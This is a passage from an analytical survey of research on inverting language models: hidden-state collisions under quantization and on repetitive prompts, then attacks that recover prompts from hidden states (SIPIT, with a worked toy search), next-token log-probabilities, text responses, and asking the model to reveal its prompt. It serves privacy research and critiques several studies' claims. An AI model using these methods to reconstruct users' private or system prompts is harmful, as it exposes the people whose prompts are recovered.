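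At 8 bits there were still no collisions. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. This is probably largely because the single largest entry across all prompts sets the rounding step for every entry. If that entry is 30, the 4-bit step is 4, so every entry between −2 and 2 becomes zero. Von Strauss calls his method intentionally conservative and notes that a separate scale for each entry could reduce the distortion. The count of 1,713 is specific to this rounding scheme, and other 4-bit schemes might produce fewer collisions.

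He also reports that the condition δ < m/√d holds at 8 bits and fails at 4 bits in the layers with collisions. But he estimates m as a value that the nearest-neighbour distance exceeds for 99% of prompts, rather than as the smallest distance, so the condition is a rule of thumb and doesn't rule out collisions. The direct count of zero collisions at 8 bits is better evidence.

In these tests, von Strauss rounded the hidden states only after the model had finished running, so no rounding error passed from one layer to the next. This resembles storing or transmitting compressed hidden states. A model that computes with rounded activations throughout could behave differently.

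### Distance per changed token

The margin treats all pairs of prompts alike, whether they differ in one token or in five hundred. Von Strauss therefore adds a second measure, the co-Lipschitz constant, for prompts of equal length:

α = min ‖F(s) − F(t)‖ / (number of positions at which s and t differ)

Suppose the states for "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" are 3 apart. The prompts differ in one position, so the ratio is 3. If the states for "The cat sat down" and "A dog lay down" are 6 apart, the ratio is 2, because three positions differ. The constant for these two pairs is 2, the smaller of the two ratios. A small constant means that some change to a prompt moves the hidden state only a little for each token changed.

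To estimate it, von Strauss sampled 50,000 pairs of prompts per layer and took the ratio that 99% of the pairs exceed. He divided both measures by the average length of the hidden states, because these vectors grow longer with depth. As prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, the scaled margin stayed fairly stable, while the scaled constant fell, especially in the larger models. He concludes that longer prompts bring the hardest pairs closer together for a given number of changed tokens.

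The sampling probably explains much of the fall in the ratio. Two random texts differ at nearly every position, so random texts of 512 tokens differ at about 32 times as many positions as random texts of 16 tokens. The ratio would therefore fall by a factor of about 32 even if the states stayed equally far apart. Measuring the effect of one changed token in a long prompt would require comparing prompts that differ in only that token.

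In the other measurements on ordinary text, hidden states don't get closer together as the text gets longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, the smallest distance between states grows over short lengths and then levels off. Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch. Its scaled margin stayed near 0.2 throughout, so training didn't gradually push the states together.

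### Long repetitive prompts

The hidden states of some prompts get arbitrarily close, which Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) call representational collapse in *Transformers need glasses!*. They compare a prompt of n tokens with a copy that repeats the last token once more, such as a string of digits ending in 1 and the same string with another 1 added. If all token vectors stay within a fixed size and the effect of position on attention fades with distance, the distance between the two last-token states goes to zero as n grows.

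The last position starts with the same vector in both prompts because the last token is the same. The first layer then adds a weighted average over all positions. With bounded attention scores, each position in a long prompt gets only a small weight, so one more token barely changes the average. The next layer therefore receives nearly identical vectors for both prompts, and the same reasoning applies there. This argument depends on the repeated token, because if the two prompts ended in different tokens, the last token's own vector would keep their states apart.

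A toy model shows how rounding can give different inputs the same hidden state. Suppose that attention is spread equally over all positions and that the hidden state is a single number, the share of tokens that are 1s. A question of ten other tokens followed by 100 ones gives 100/110, or about 0.9091. With 101 ones, the result is 101/111, or about 0.9099. In bf16, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, so both values round to 0.9102.

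Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked the model how many ones a sequence contains and compared the last-layer representations for two sequences, one with an extra 1. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest the number format can represent. With random digits that ended in one or two 1s, the difference also shrank with length, but much more slowly. The toy model behaves the same way. If only 10 of the 100 digits are ones, an extra 1 at the end changes the share from 0.091 to 0.099, ten times the change for a string of ones.

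This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, which guarantees a positive margin only up to a fixed prompt length. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found also end in a repeated token, in their case blank lines, but random samples of web text rarely contain long runs of one token.

Barbero and colleagues propose breaking up the repetition. When they asked Gemma to copy a long string of ones, the representations converged, but with a comma after every third digit they stayed well apart. In the toy model, 100 ones with 33 commas give a share of 0.699, and one more 1 gives 0.701, which is still a different number in bf16. The remedy changes the prompt, not the model, so it only helps someone who knows that a prompt is repetitive. They also show that the assumption about position matters. They construct two alternating patterns of attention scores whose weights stay a fixed distance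 apart at every length, so a different way of encoding position might prevent the collapse.

They connect the collapse to errors in Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model. Asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ends in 0, Gemini began to answer 1 at around 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first. These errors are weaker evidence than the Gemma measurements, because a model can give a wrong answer even if its hidden state still contains the right one. A hint in the prompt to check carefully improved the answers significantly, so the information was still there when the model processed the hint.

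To explain the difference between first and last digits, Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how strongly the last-token state can respond to a small change in each input token. The limit adds up the routes information can take from that token to the last position. Early tokens have many routes through the positions after them, while the last token's information passes only through its own position. Because this is an upper limit, it can show that a token has little influence, but not that an early token has a lot.

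Rotary embeddings don't obviously fade with distance, so the first theorem may not cover them. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result that covers them. It considers a fixed opening followed by n copies of one token. As n grows, the last-token state approaches the state the model would give that token alone, so the opening has less and less effect on it. The previous section's example of "the" and "the the" is an exact collision of this kind, and a start marker only delays the convergence.

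They checked this in LLaMA-2 with inputs made of a start marker, a short opening and 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". They compared only the output of the first attention layer, which was very close to the output for the single word without a marker. LLaMA-2 and Gemma 7B date from 2023 and 2024, so the lengths at which their states merge may not apply to current models.

In theory, hidden states might collapse for much more than repetitive text. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives that, in very long contexts, the final hidden state depends only on the current token, however many layers the model has. The derivation assumes that the hidden states at every layer behave like a statistically steady process in which distant positions are almost independent. If ordinary text met this assumption at moderate lengths, the final hidden states of prompts with the same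 last token would converge as the prompts grew longer. Von Strauss's margins show no sign of this and stay stable up to 512 tokens. Ordinary text has names, topics and instructions that attention can pick out, so it is poorly modeled by attention that spreads equally over all tokens.

### Counting the available states

For long enough prompts, collisions in the last-token state are certain on any real computer, because there are more prompts than possible states. One last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B in a 16-bit format takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so at most 2^65,536 different states exist. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so specifying one token takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. Since 65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,862, there are more prompts of 3,863 tokens than there are states, and at least two of these prompts must have the same state.

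The limit depends on the number format:

| Bits per entry | Length beyond which some last-token states must coincide |
|---|---|
| 32 | about 7,720 tokens |
| 16 | about 3,860 tokens |
| 8 | about 1,930 tokens |
| 4 | about 965 tokens |

Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens. At that length, with each number in the hidden state stored in 16 bits, there are on average more than 2^2,100,000 prompts for every possible state. This average doesn't depend on the weights, so training can't change it. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic.

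The count includes every sequence of tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If sensible text carries only 4 bits of information per token, sensible prompts would outnumber the states at about 16,400 tokens, still far below the model's maximum. But real states use only a small part of the 2^65,536 values, many of which represent enormous numbers or no number at all. Collisions therefore begin earlier than the count requires, and the repeated ones show that they can begin much earlier.

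A random search would almost certainly miss the collisions that must exist by the counting argument. If the states of long prompts were spread evenly over all available values, two random prompts would have the same state with probability 2^−65,536. Finding no collision in billions of comparisons is therefore not evidence that none exist.

The limit doesn't apply to the hidden-state matrix because the matrix grows with the prompt. Each additional token takes 17 bits to specify and adds 65,536 bits of hidden state. The extra bits don't by themselves prevent collisions, but two matrices collide only if every row matches, not just the last. Prompts of different lengths have matrices with different numbers of rows, so 100 ones can't be confused with 101 ones. If the lengths are equal, the rows before the first position where the prompts differ are identical, so the matrices can match only if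 two different tokens after the same opening produce the same hidden state. The test with every possible next token found no collisions of this kind.

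## Exact recovery of a prompt from its hidden states at every position

Someone who has a decoder's weights and its hidden states at every position of a prompt can recover the prompt exactly, one token at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) call their method SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates). Thomas and colleagues had already published a similar token-by-token search, aimed at companies that run models for others. SIPIT adds a proof that the search finds the right text, and a way of ordering candidate tokens so that the search usually tries only a small part of the vocabulary.

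### One token at a time

In a decoder, the hidden state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. Once we have the earlier tokens, the state at the next position therefore has just one unknown. The search goes like this:

1. Start with an empty text.
2. Append a candidate token to the text recovered so far and run the model up to the layer that the hidden states came from.
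3. Compare the candidate's hidden state with the observed state at that position.
4. If they match, keep the token and move to the next position. If not, try another candidate.

Suppose a toy decoder has a vocabulary of three words, with the vectors (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "cat" and (2, 2) for "sat". The hidden state of a word is its own vector plus half the vector of the word before it. The attacker has the two hidden states of the prompt "cat sat", which are (0, 1) and (2, 2.5).

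| Candidate | State at position 1 | State at position 2, after "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| cat | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| sat | (2, 2) | (2, 2.5) |
| Observed | (0, 1) | (2, 2.5) |

An attacker who tries the words in the order of the table needs two trials to find "cat" and three more to find "sat", five in total. Trying whole two-word prompts could take up to nine.

A mistake at the first position would show up at the second. If the attacker had wrongly chosen "the", the candidates for position 2 would have the states (1.5, 0), (0.5, 1) and (2.5, 2), and none of them would match the observed state.

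The search needs at most T × |V| trials for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| entries. For 20 tokens on GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 entries, that is about one million trials, compared with about 10^94 possible prompts of that length. Nikolaou and colleagues describe this as linear time, but the bound is on the number of trials, and a trial at a late position takes somewhat longer because the new token attends to more earlier ones.

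The attacker needs the model's weights up to the chosen layer, its tokeniser, and the hidden state at every position, in order. An attacker who doesn't know which layer the states came from could probably identify it by testing the first token at each layer, since no candidate should match at the wrong one.

### The guarantee and the tolerance

The search is certain to find the right token only if no other token would produce the same hidden state after the same prefix. Nikolaou and colleagues derive this condition from their injectivity theorem. The theorem implies that the |V| prompts that share the prefix and differ only in the last token almost surely have different last-token states at the chosen layer, so exactly one of these states equals the observed one.

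On a real computer, the same prompt can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the search has to accept any state within a small distance ε of the observed one. The relevant separation margin is

Δ = min ‖F(v) − F(w)‖ over all pairs of different tokens v and w

where F(v) is the hidden state at the current position if the next token is v. By the half-margin argument of the previous section, only the right token passes if the observed state is off by at most ε and ε is less than Δ/2.

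This margin compares only continuations of one prefix, so it is at least as large as the margin over all prompts of the same length. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues appended each of 1,000 tokens to each of 100 prompts. The smallest distance between two continuations of a prompt averaged 1.85 after the first layer and 4.64 after the last. The full vocabulary would give somewhat lower values because it contains more pairs that might be close.

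An attacker doesn't know Δ in advance. If ε is too small, the search rejects the right token, and if it is too large, the search may accept a wrong one. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small ε and raising it only when no token matches, or setting it from the hidden states of texts the attacker already has. A third option is to compute the state of every token in the vocabulary and take the nearest, which needs no tolerance but takes |V| trials at each position. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the method of Thomas and colleagues has to score the whole vocabulary this way.

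### Ordering the candidates

Trying tokens in random order means testing half the vocabulary on average. SIPIT tests far fewer tokens by using the fact that a transformer's layers can process any vector at a position, even one that is not the embedding of any token.

At each position, the search keeps a proxy, a vector e of the same length as a token embedding. It runs the model with e in place of the unknown token and takes a gradient-descent step on e to bring the resulting hidden state, F(e), closer to the observed state h:

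new e = e − γ ∇ ½‖F(e) − h‖²

where γ is the step size. It then tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the new e. If the token fails, the search takes another gradient step and tests the next one.

In the toy example, suppose the proxy e for position 2 starts at the vector for "the", (1, 0). Its hidden state after "cat" is (1, 0.5), and the observed state (2, 2.5) minus this one is (1, 2). In this simple decoder, the step adds γ times that difference to e. With γ = 0.6, e becomes (1.6, 1.2), which is 0.9 from "sat", 1.3 from "the" and 1.6 from "cat". The search therefore tests "sat" first and finds the match in one trial instead of three.

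The toy decoder is so simple that the gradient always points straight at the answer. In a real network, the proxy may settle far from the right token, at a point where every small change makes the match worse. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes this problem for a more direct attack, which optimises the choice of tokens itself and could fail on models with many layers and a large vocabulary because it got stuck at such points. In SIPIT, a stuck proxy only slows the search, which never tests a token twice and so eventually reaches the right one. Nikolaou and colleagues also limit the length of the gradient and, every 50 trials, move the proxy to the nearest untried token.

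### Tests on prompts of 10 to 100 tokens

SIPIT recovered every token of every prompt in the experiments that Nikolaou and colleagues report. The times are averages on a single graphics processor.

| Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100, of which 90 sentences and 10 random token sequences | 20 | 28 s |
| GPT-2 | 50 from its training data | 100 | 146 s |
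| GPT-2 | 50 from Wikipedia | 100 | 129 s |
| GPT-2 | 50 random token sequences | 100 | 107 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 549 s |

On the 20-token prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues compared SIPIT with two alternatives. The same search in random order also recovered everything, but it took 3,890 seconds per prompt, about 140 times as long as SIPIT. HardPrompts, which Wen and colleagues designed to find prompts for models that combine images and text, ran for 6,133 seconds per prompt and recovered nothing. The comparison with HardPrompts is not very informative, since it searches for prompts that work about as well as the original, and Nikolaou and colleagues had to replace its objective to use it here.

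Exhaustive search may also be able to run faster than the random-order time implies. Half a million trials in 3,890 seconds is about 8 milliseconds per trial, which suggests that the candidates ran one at a time. A graphics processor can run many short inputs together, so an attacker who tests candidates in large batches could probably close much of the gap. Batching would make the attack easier, even though the gradient would matter less.

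On the two larger models, SIPIT tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each prompt token, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. Nikolaou and colleagues take the constant share as confirmation that the work grows in proportion to vocabulary size, but two models that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for a scaling law.

Nikolaou and colleagues also present the 4-bit runs as a test of robustness to noise, but they don't specify which model ran the candidates. If the same 4-bit model produced both the observed states and the candidates' states, the two would contain the same rounding, and there would be no error to tolerate. The runs do show that SIPIT works on a model with 4-bit weights. The half-margin theorem supports robustness to errors in the hidden states themselves.

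In a further experiment with prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, recovery time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, although each trial passes through more layers to reach a deeper one. Nikolaou and colleagues think the search needs fewer trials in deep layers, which would offset the extra work.

These texts are short. A hundred tokens is about a paragraph, while GPT-2 accepts about 1,000 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B about 128,000. On GPT-2, the method took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds per token for both 20-token and 100-token prompts, so the measurements show no sign that it breaks down with length, and there is no theoretical reason to expect that either. Last-token states do merge for some long repetitive prompts, but those prompts differ in how often they repeat the last token, whereas the candidates at one position all end in different tokens.

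Time would be the main obstacle for an attacker. Recovering ten tokens from the hidden states of the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B took 549 seconds. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would take about 15 hours on one processor. An attacker can't recover several positions in parallel, because each position needs the tokens before it, but several processors could split the work of testing candidate tokens at one position.

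Other attacks have been less exact on longer text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) evaluates privacy attacks on language models that run partly on a user's machine and partly on a server. In its tests without any defence, an inversion attack had recovery rates between 77% and 90% on Wikipedia text and code of 64 and 128 tokens, and on 32-token openings of dialogues.

### Committing to a token only once

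*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) is an independent study of gradient-based recovery from the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Its method also goes through the prompt position by position, but it tests tokens only after moving the proxy for up to a fixed number of gradient steps. It then lists the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the proxy, tests them in order, and keeps the first one that reproduces the observed state. If none does, it keeps the nearest.

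The prompts were the first ten tokens of web pages. The share that the method recovered exactly depended strongly on its two settings:

| Maximum gradient steps | Tokens it may test per position | Prompts | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the longer candidate list and conclude that most errors were near misses. But they also doubled the number of steps. In a separate sweep with the list fixed at 2,000 tokens, 2,000 steps gave 84%, so more steps alone may account for over half of the gain, though this estimate is rough because the samples differ. The longest list also covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which brings the method closer to trying every token.

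The method failed mostly on common words. With the middle settings, it got 542 tokens wrong, and 417 of them begin with a space, which marks the start of a word in GPT-2's vocabulary. "The", "and", "of" and the comma came up most often. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the layout of the embedding table. Common function words have embeddings that lie close together, so a small error in the proxy is enough to put a neighbour ahead of the right word. Names, digits and technical terms lie further apart, and the method recovered them more reliably.

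This explanation is plausible, but the counts don't establish it. They are not failure rates, and "the" occurs so often that it would be near the top of the list even if every token were equally hard to recover. Many of the failures probably also follow from earlier ones, because a wrong token makes the prefix wrong for later positions. Consistent with this, the roughly 150 prompts that contained an error had between three and four wrong tokens each on average. The SIPIT experiments support the explanation better, because random token sequences took less time to recover than natural text. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest this is because random sequences have more isolated hidden states, but random sequences also contain very few function words.

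After choosing each token, Słowikowski and Majewski run it through the model and add the squared difference between its hidden state and the observed one to a running total. For prompts recovered exactly, the total stayed near 10^−11. For the others, it jumped at the first wrong token and ended about ten orders of magnitude higher. An attacker can therefore tell whether a recovery succeeded, and where it went wrong, without seeing the original text.

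They consider this signal an advantage over SIPIT. SIPIT has much the same check, though, because it compares every token with the observed state before accepting it. If it accepted a wrong token, it would normally try the whole vocabulary at the next position without finding a match, as in the toy example. Their method does add a record of how the proxy moves, which shows, for instance, that the first position converges fastest and that later ones get progressively harder.

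Słowikowski and Majewski also ran the published SIPIT code on 100 of these prompts, and it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. On the same prompts, their own method recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token with the middle settings, and 96% at 30.6 seconds with the largest. SIPIT is faster because it tests a token after every gradient step and stops at the first match. The rerun independently confirms the main SIPIT result, though it used the same small model and prompts half as long.

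### From every position to the last one

SIPIT only needs the |V| possible next tokens to have different hidden states after the prefix it has already recovered. The last-token theorem is stronger, since it separates every pair of prompts.

SIPIT can therefore work even on a model for which the theorem is false. In the rotary decoder without a start marker, "the" and "the the" have the same last-token state, but SIPIT would still recover each prompt because their matrices have one row and two rows, respectively. It would also distinguish "Ann saw Bob today" from "Bob saw Ann today" in the one-layer decoder that ignores position, because the first row differs between "Ann" and "Bob".

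The perfect recovery rates are therefore not evidence for the last-token theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues go too far in writing that SIPIT's success "confirms empirically that collisions do not occur in practice". The search stops at the first match, after about 0.2% of the vocabulary on the larger models, and never checks whether any of the remaining tokens would also match. Their exhaustive comparison of all continuations of ten prompts is better evidence, but it too only compares continuations of the same prefix.

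The search depends heavily on having the hidden state at every position. If one state is missing, the attacker has to guess two tokens at once and check each pair against the next observed state. On GPT-2 that means up to 2.5 billion pairs, which would take more than seven months at 8 milliseconds per trial. Each further missing state in a row multiplies the number of candidates by 50,257. If only the last state of a 20-token prompt is left, the attacker is back to 10^94 candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient algorithm for that case.

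*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) describes SIPIT as reconstructing a prompt from its last-token state in linear time, but SIPIT uses the hidden states at every position. In Bell's own experiment, a network trained on 500,000 examples to reconstruct 32-token texts from a single last-token state, taken from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, got 7.8% of the tokens right and no text entirely right. With the same model, layer and text length, a version of the network that received the hidden state of every position recovered 94% of 500 test texts exactly and 99.8% of the tokens. The first network's failure doesn't prove that a text can't be recovered from its last-token state.

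Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) also point out in *GPT, But Backwards* that SIPIT has an easier task than methods that start from a model's output, because it is given a hidden state for every token. Their own method searches for the prompt using the model's next-token scores and, like SIPIT, the model's weights. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered 93.7% of random five-token prompts but only 0.2% of random ten-token prompts.

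## Approximate recovery from one hidden state, from outputs, or without the weights

The token-by-token search needs the model's weights and a hidden state for every position, and it is slow on long prompts. An attacker who lacks the weights or most of the states usually trains an inverter, as in vec2text, on texts paired with the numbers the model computed for them. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* describes the task with Bayes' theorem:

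p(text | numbers) ∝ p(numbers | text) × p(text)

The first factor on the right measures how well a text fits the numbers, and the second measures how likely anyone is to write that text. If "The cat sat down" and "The cat sat dawn" fit the numbers equally well, the second factor favours "down". An inverter learns the second factor from its training texts, so it does worse on texts unlike them and tends to replace unusual wording with common wording.

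### Next-token probabilities

*Language Model Inversion* recovers prompts from the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gives to each possible next token. The researchers first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts. Far from the replaced word, the most likely next tokens could have almost the same probabilities as before, but many of the bits storing the probabilities still differed, mostly for unlikely tokens. This was a reason to give the inverter all 32,000 probabilities, but it was weaker evidence that the prompt is recoverable, because even a tiny numerical change can flip bits.

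Their inverter, like the one in vec2text, is a fine-tuned T5-base model, which takes vectors of 768 numbers. To match that size, they took the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities, split the list into 42 pieces of up to 768, and passed each piece through a small network. They trained it on 2.33 million instructions, with a limit of 64 tokens. The inverter exactly recovered 26.6% of held-out prompts from the base model's probabilities and 23.4% from the chat version's. On code prompts from another collection, the rates were 10.5% and 8.2%.

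Asking the model to reveal its prompt was sometimes more effective. The best of 20 such requests recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly from the base model, but none from the chat version.

Many services don't return the full probabilities, but some let the user add a bias to a token's score. If the top token scores 5 and "dog" scores 3.2, "dog" becomes the model's choice once its bias exceeds 1.8. Trying different biases reveals the gap between the two scores. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, measuring every gap to 16 bits takes about half a million requests.

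### Why a few thousand probabilities are enough

Nazir and colleagues found that most of these requests are unnecessary, because the probabilities depend on far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has entries. The model computes the score of vocabulary entry i as wᵢ·h. Here h is the final last-token state, which has D numbers, and wᵢ is that entry's row in the output matrix. Softmax then gives

log pᵢ = wᵢ·h − c

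where c is the same for every entry. Subtracting the log-probability of entry j removes it:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h

These differences are linear in h, so all of them together have at most D degrees of freedom.

In a toy model with D = 2, the four vocabulary entries "the", "cat", "sat" and "down" have rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). If h is (2, 1), their scores are 2, 1, 3 and 0. Subtracting the log-probability of "down" from those of "the" and "cat" gives 2 and 1, the two entries of h. The same difference for "sat" must be their sum, 3, so measuring it adds no information about h.

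Llama 2 7B has a D of 4,096, so 4,097 log-probabilities can determine the other 27,903. The differences must be independent, and those from the first D vocabulary entries apparently weren't quite independent, so Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen entries. An attacker who doesn't know the output matrix can recover h only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, but a trained inverter can still use the result.

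Apart from rounding, the probabilities for one step therefore contain as much information as the final last-token state. The recovery rates are consistent with this. With one step of compressed probabilities, the new inverter exactly recovered 27.0% of prompts from the base model, compared with 26.6% for the earlier method.

### Probabilities from several steps

Compression made it practical to use probabilities from several generated tokens. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, Nazir and colleagues estimate that one step needs about 4,600 log-probabilities, so 21 steps need fewer than one step did without compression. Their method, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), turns each step into one vector and gives the sequence of vectors to a T5-base inverter.

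The table shows the percentage of prompts recovered exactly. The third column is for output2prompt, a 2024 method that uses only the model's text responses. The results in the last column are from 64 steps for Llama 2 Chat and 32 for the other two models.

| Model and prompts | One step, earlier method | Text responses only | PILS, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, instructions | 23.4 | 21.1 | 51.1 |
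| Llama 2 Chat, code prompts | 8.2 | 16.9 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, conversations | 6.6 | 1.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 2 base, instructions | 26.6 | 41.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, instructions | not tested | not tested | 32.6 |

An inverter trained on 16 steps also improved from 23.4% to 56.7% on code prompts when given 32. Nazir and colleagues suggest that a model may not reveal some parts of the prompt until later in its response. In exact arithmetic, the state at the first step almost surely determines the whole prompt, so later steps mainly make the same information easier to extract.

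PILS still failed on 87% of conversation prompts, which differ from the training instructions. Nazir and colleagues think Llama 3 is harder to invert because developers trained it more thoroughly to be safe and follow instructions, but they call those results preliminary. For the Llama 2 base model, the best direct request again beat the inverter, 61.5% to 48.1% on code prompts and 64.5% to 35.4% on conversations.

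### One text response

With only a text response, the injectivity theorem no longer helps, because many prompts can produce the same response. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, therefore look for any prompt that would lead to a similar response, and hope to find the original among them. PTP stands for previous-token prediction. Their inverter runs backwards: given the end of a text, it predicts the token that came before. They trained it like this:

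1. For each of the roughly 150,000 entries in the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, let the model continue from that token for up to 256 tokens.
2. Reverse the order of the tokens in each text.
3. Train a new model from scratch to predict the next token of the reversed texts.
4. Fine-tune it on 400 real prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, each followed by the model's own response, with the whole sequence reversed.

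Suppose the prompt was "What did the cat do?" and the response "It sat down". The inverter receives "down sat It" and should continue with "? do cat the did What". One pass over the vocabulary requires generating about 38 million tokens, which takes an hour on one GPU.

On 100 held-out prompts, Suhail and colleagues report an "exact match" of 64.77 for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B and 35.14 for the base version. They define exact match as identity with the original prompt, but these figures can't be the percentage of prompts recovered whole. A prompt recovered whole has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 would have to be at least 64.77, but it is 63.64. The figures are more likely some average over tokens. The histograms show many reconstructions with near-perfect scores, so the inverter probably recovered a good share of the prompts exactly, but how many is unclear.

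The chat model may be easier to invert because its responses often repeat the question. In one example, the prompt is a question on how to reach out to competitors about their pricing strategies, and the response opens with almost the same words. The inverter generated seven candidate prompts, one of which was correct. An attacker could run all seven through the model, but several would probably produce similar responses, so this might not identify the right one.

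Suhail and colleagues compare the assumptions of three methods:

| | *Language Model Inversion* | output2prompt | PTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | all next-token probabilities | text responses | text responses |
| Training data | 2.33 million instructions | 30,000 instructions | none, or generated by the model |
| Needed per prompt | vocabulary size × bits of precision | about 64 responses | one response |
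| Prompts returned | one | one | several |
| Use on other models | poor across Llama 2 sizes | moderate | works on GPT-4o |

The comparison favours PTP too much. "None" leaves out the 400 real prompts, which came from the same collection as the test prompts. When Suhail and colleagues fine-tuned on 30,000 prompts from another collection instead, BLEU fell from 63 to 26. The first method's large request count applies only if a service hides its probabilities, and its original paper reports that the method transfers within a model family. For PTP, exact recovery needs the target model's tokeniser. The inverter's exact-match score dropped to 17 on responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, which uses a different tokeniser, and was also much lower for GPT-4o. In both cases the reconstructions matched the original prompts better in meaning than in wording.

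### One hidden state

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover prompts from a single final-layer state of LLaMA 3.2 1B. A two-layer network expands the state's 2,048 numbers into 48 vectors. A T5-base model takes these vectors in place of word embeddings and writes the prompt token by token. They trained it on about 2.55 million prompts that they had run through LLaMA.

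The test used 1,024 prompts, each asking the model to say "hello" and a keyword and nothing else. The inverter's training data contained no prompts with this wording. The inverter reproduced the keyword in 88.7% of cases, and the average cosine similarity in meaning between its output and the original prompt was 0.82. It recovered the request but not the phrasing, writing "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words" for the keyword "coping". Its errors included changing "influenza" to "influen" and "sadness" to "sleep".

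This is weak evidence that one state preserves a whole prompt, because the model was about to produce the keyword from that state. Multiplying the state by the output matrix gave the right keyword 94.3% of the time in the study, more often than the inverter did. The rest of the prompt was a fixed instruction, and the main test set had only 50 keywords. The study also used estimated states, so some of the inverter's errors may come from the estimates.

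### How much one state retains of ordinary text

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how well text from varied web pages can be recovered from the last-token state. He considers a model invertible if someone can find a method that reconstructs its inputs with about 24 hours of training on an H100 GPU. This is stricter than injectivity, which he accepts almost certainly holds for language models on any finite collection of texts.

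In his test, he froze a model and trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from the model's final last-token state alone. The figures are the percentage of tokens that the decoder got right, each in its correct position:

| Model and text | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, web pages | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters, web pages | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
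| BERT large, web pages | 40.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| BERT large, mathematical web pages | 72.3 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 9.6 |

At 512 tokens, the decoder recovered almost nothing. In a separate test of smaller models, a network with random weights scored 4.7% at that length, a score that a decoder might reach by guessing common words at every position.

The vector's size isn't the main limit. Badger also trained autoencoders, which are trained only to compress a text into one vector and reproduce it. At 256 tokens, a transformer autoencoder reproduced 95.4% of the tokens, and one that combines positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention reproduced 99.6%. Badger concludes that training a model to predict the next token does little to make it store the whole input in one vector, since a prediction usually depends on a few earlier tokens.

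Badger's claim that these vectors contain little information about the input is too strong. The test measures what one decoder can learn to extract within a fixed budget, so it gives a lower limit on the information they contain. It also misses some information known to be there. When Badger froze his trained autoencoders and trained new decoders for them, the new decoders recovered only about four-fifths as many tokens as the originals had.

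His figures also seem to conflict with the 27% exact recovery from Llama 2, where the probabilities carry the same information as one state. Badger attributes the difference to length and variety. The test instructions in that collection average 26 tokens, and prompts to chatbots resemble one another more than web pages do. His results for shorter texts and for mathematical pages support both explanations. His scoring is also harsher, because one extra word at the start of a reconstruction puts nearly every later token in the wrong position.

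### Long prompts from a middle layer

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* starts from the hidden states at every position, as SIPIT does, but reconstructs all the tokens together. Dong and colleagues feed the model a vector for each unknown token and adjust all the vectors by gradient descent until the model's hidden states match the observed ones. They then replace each vector with the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it.

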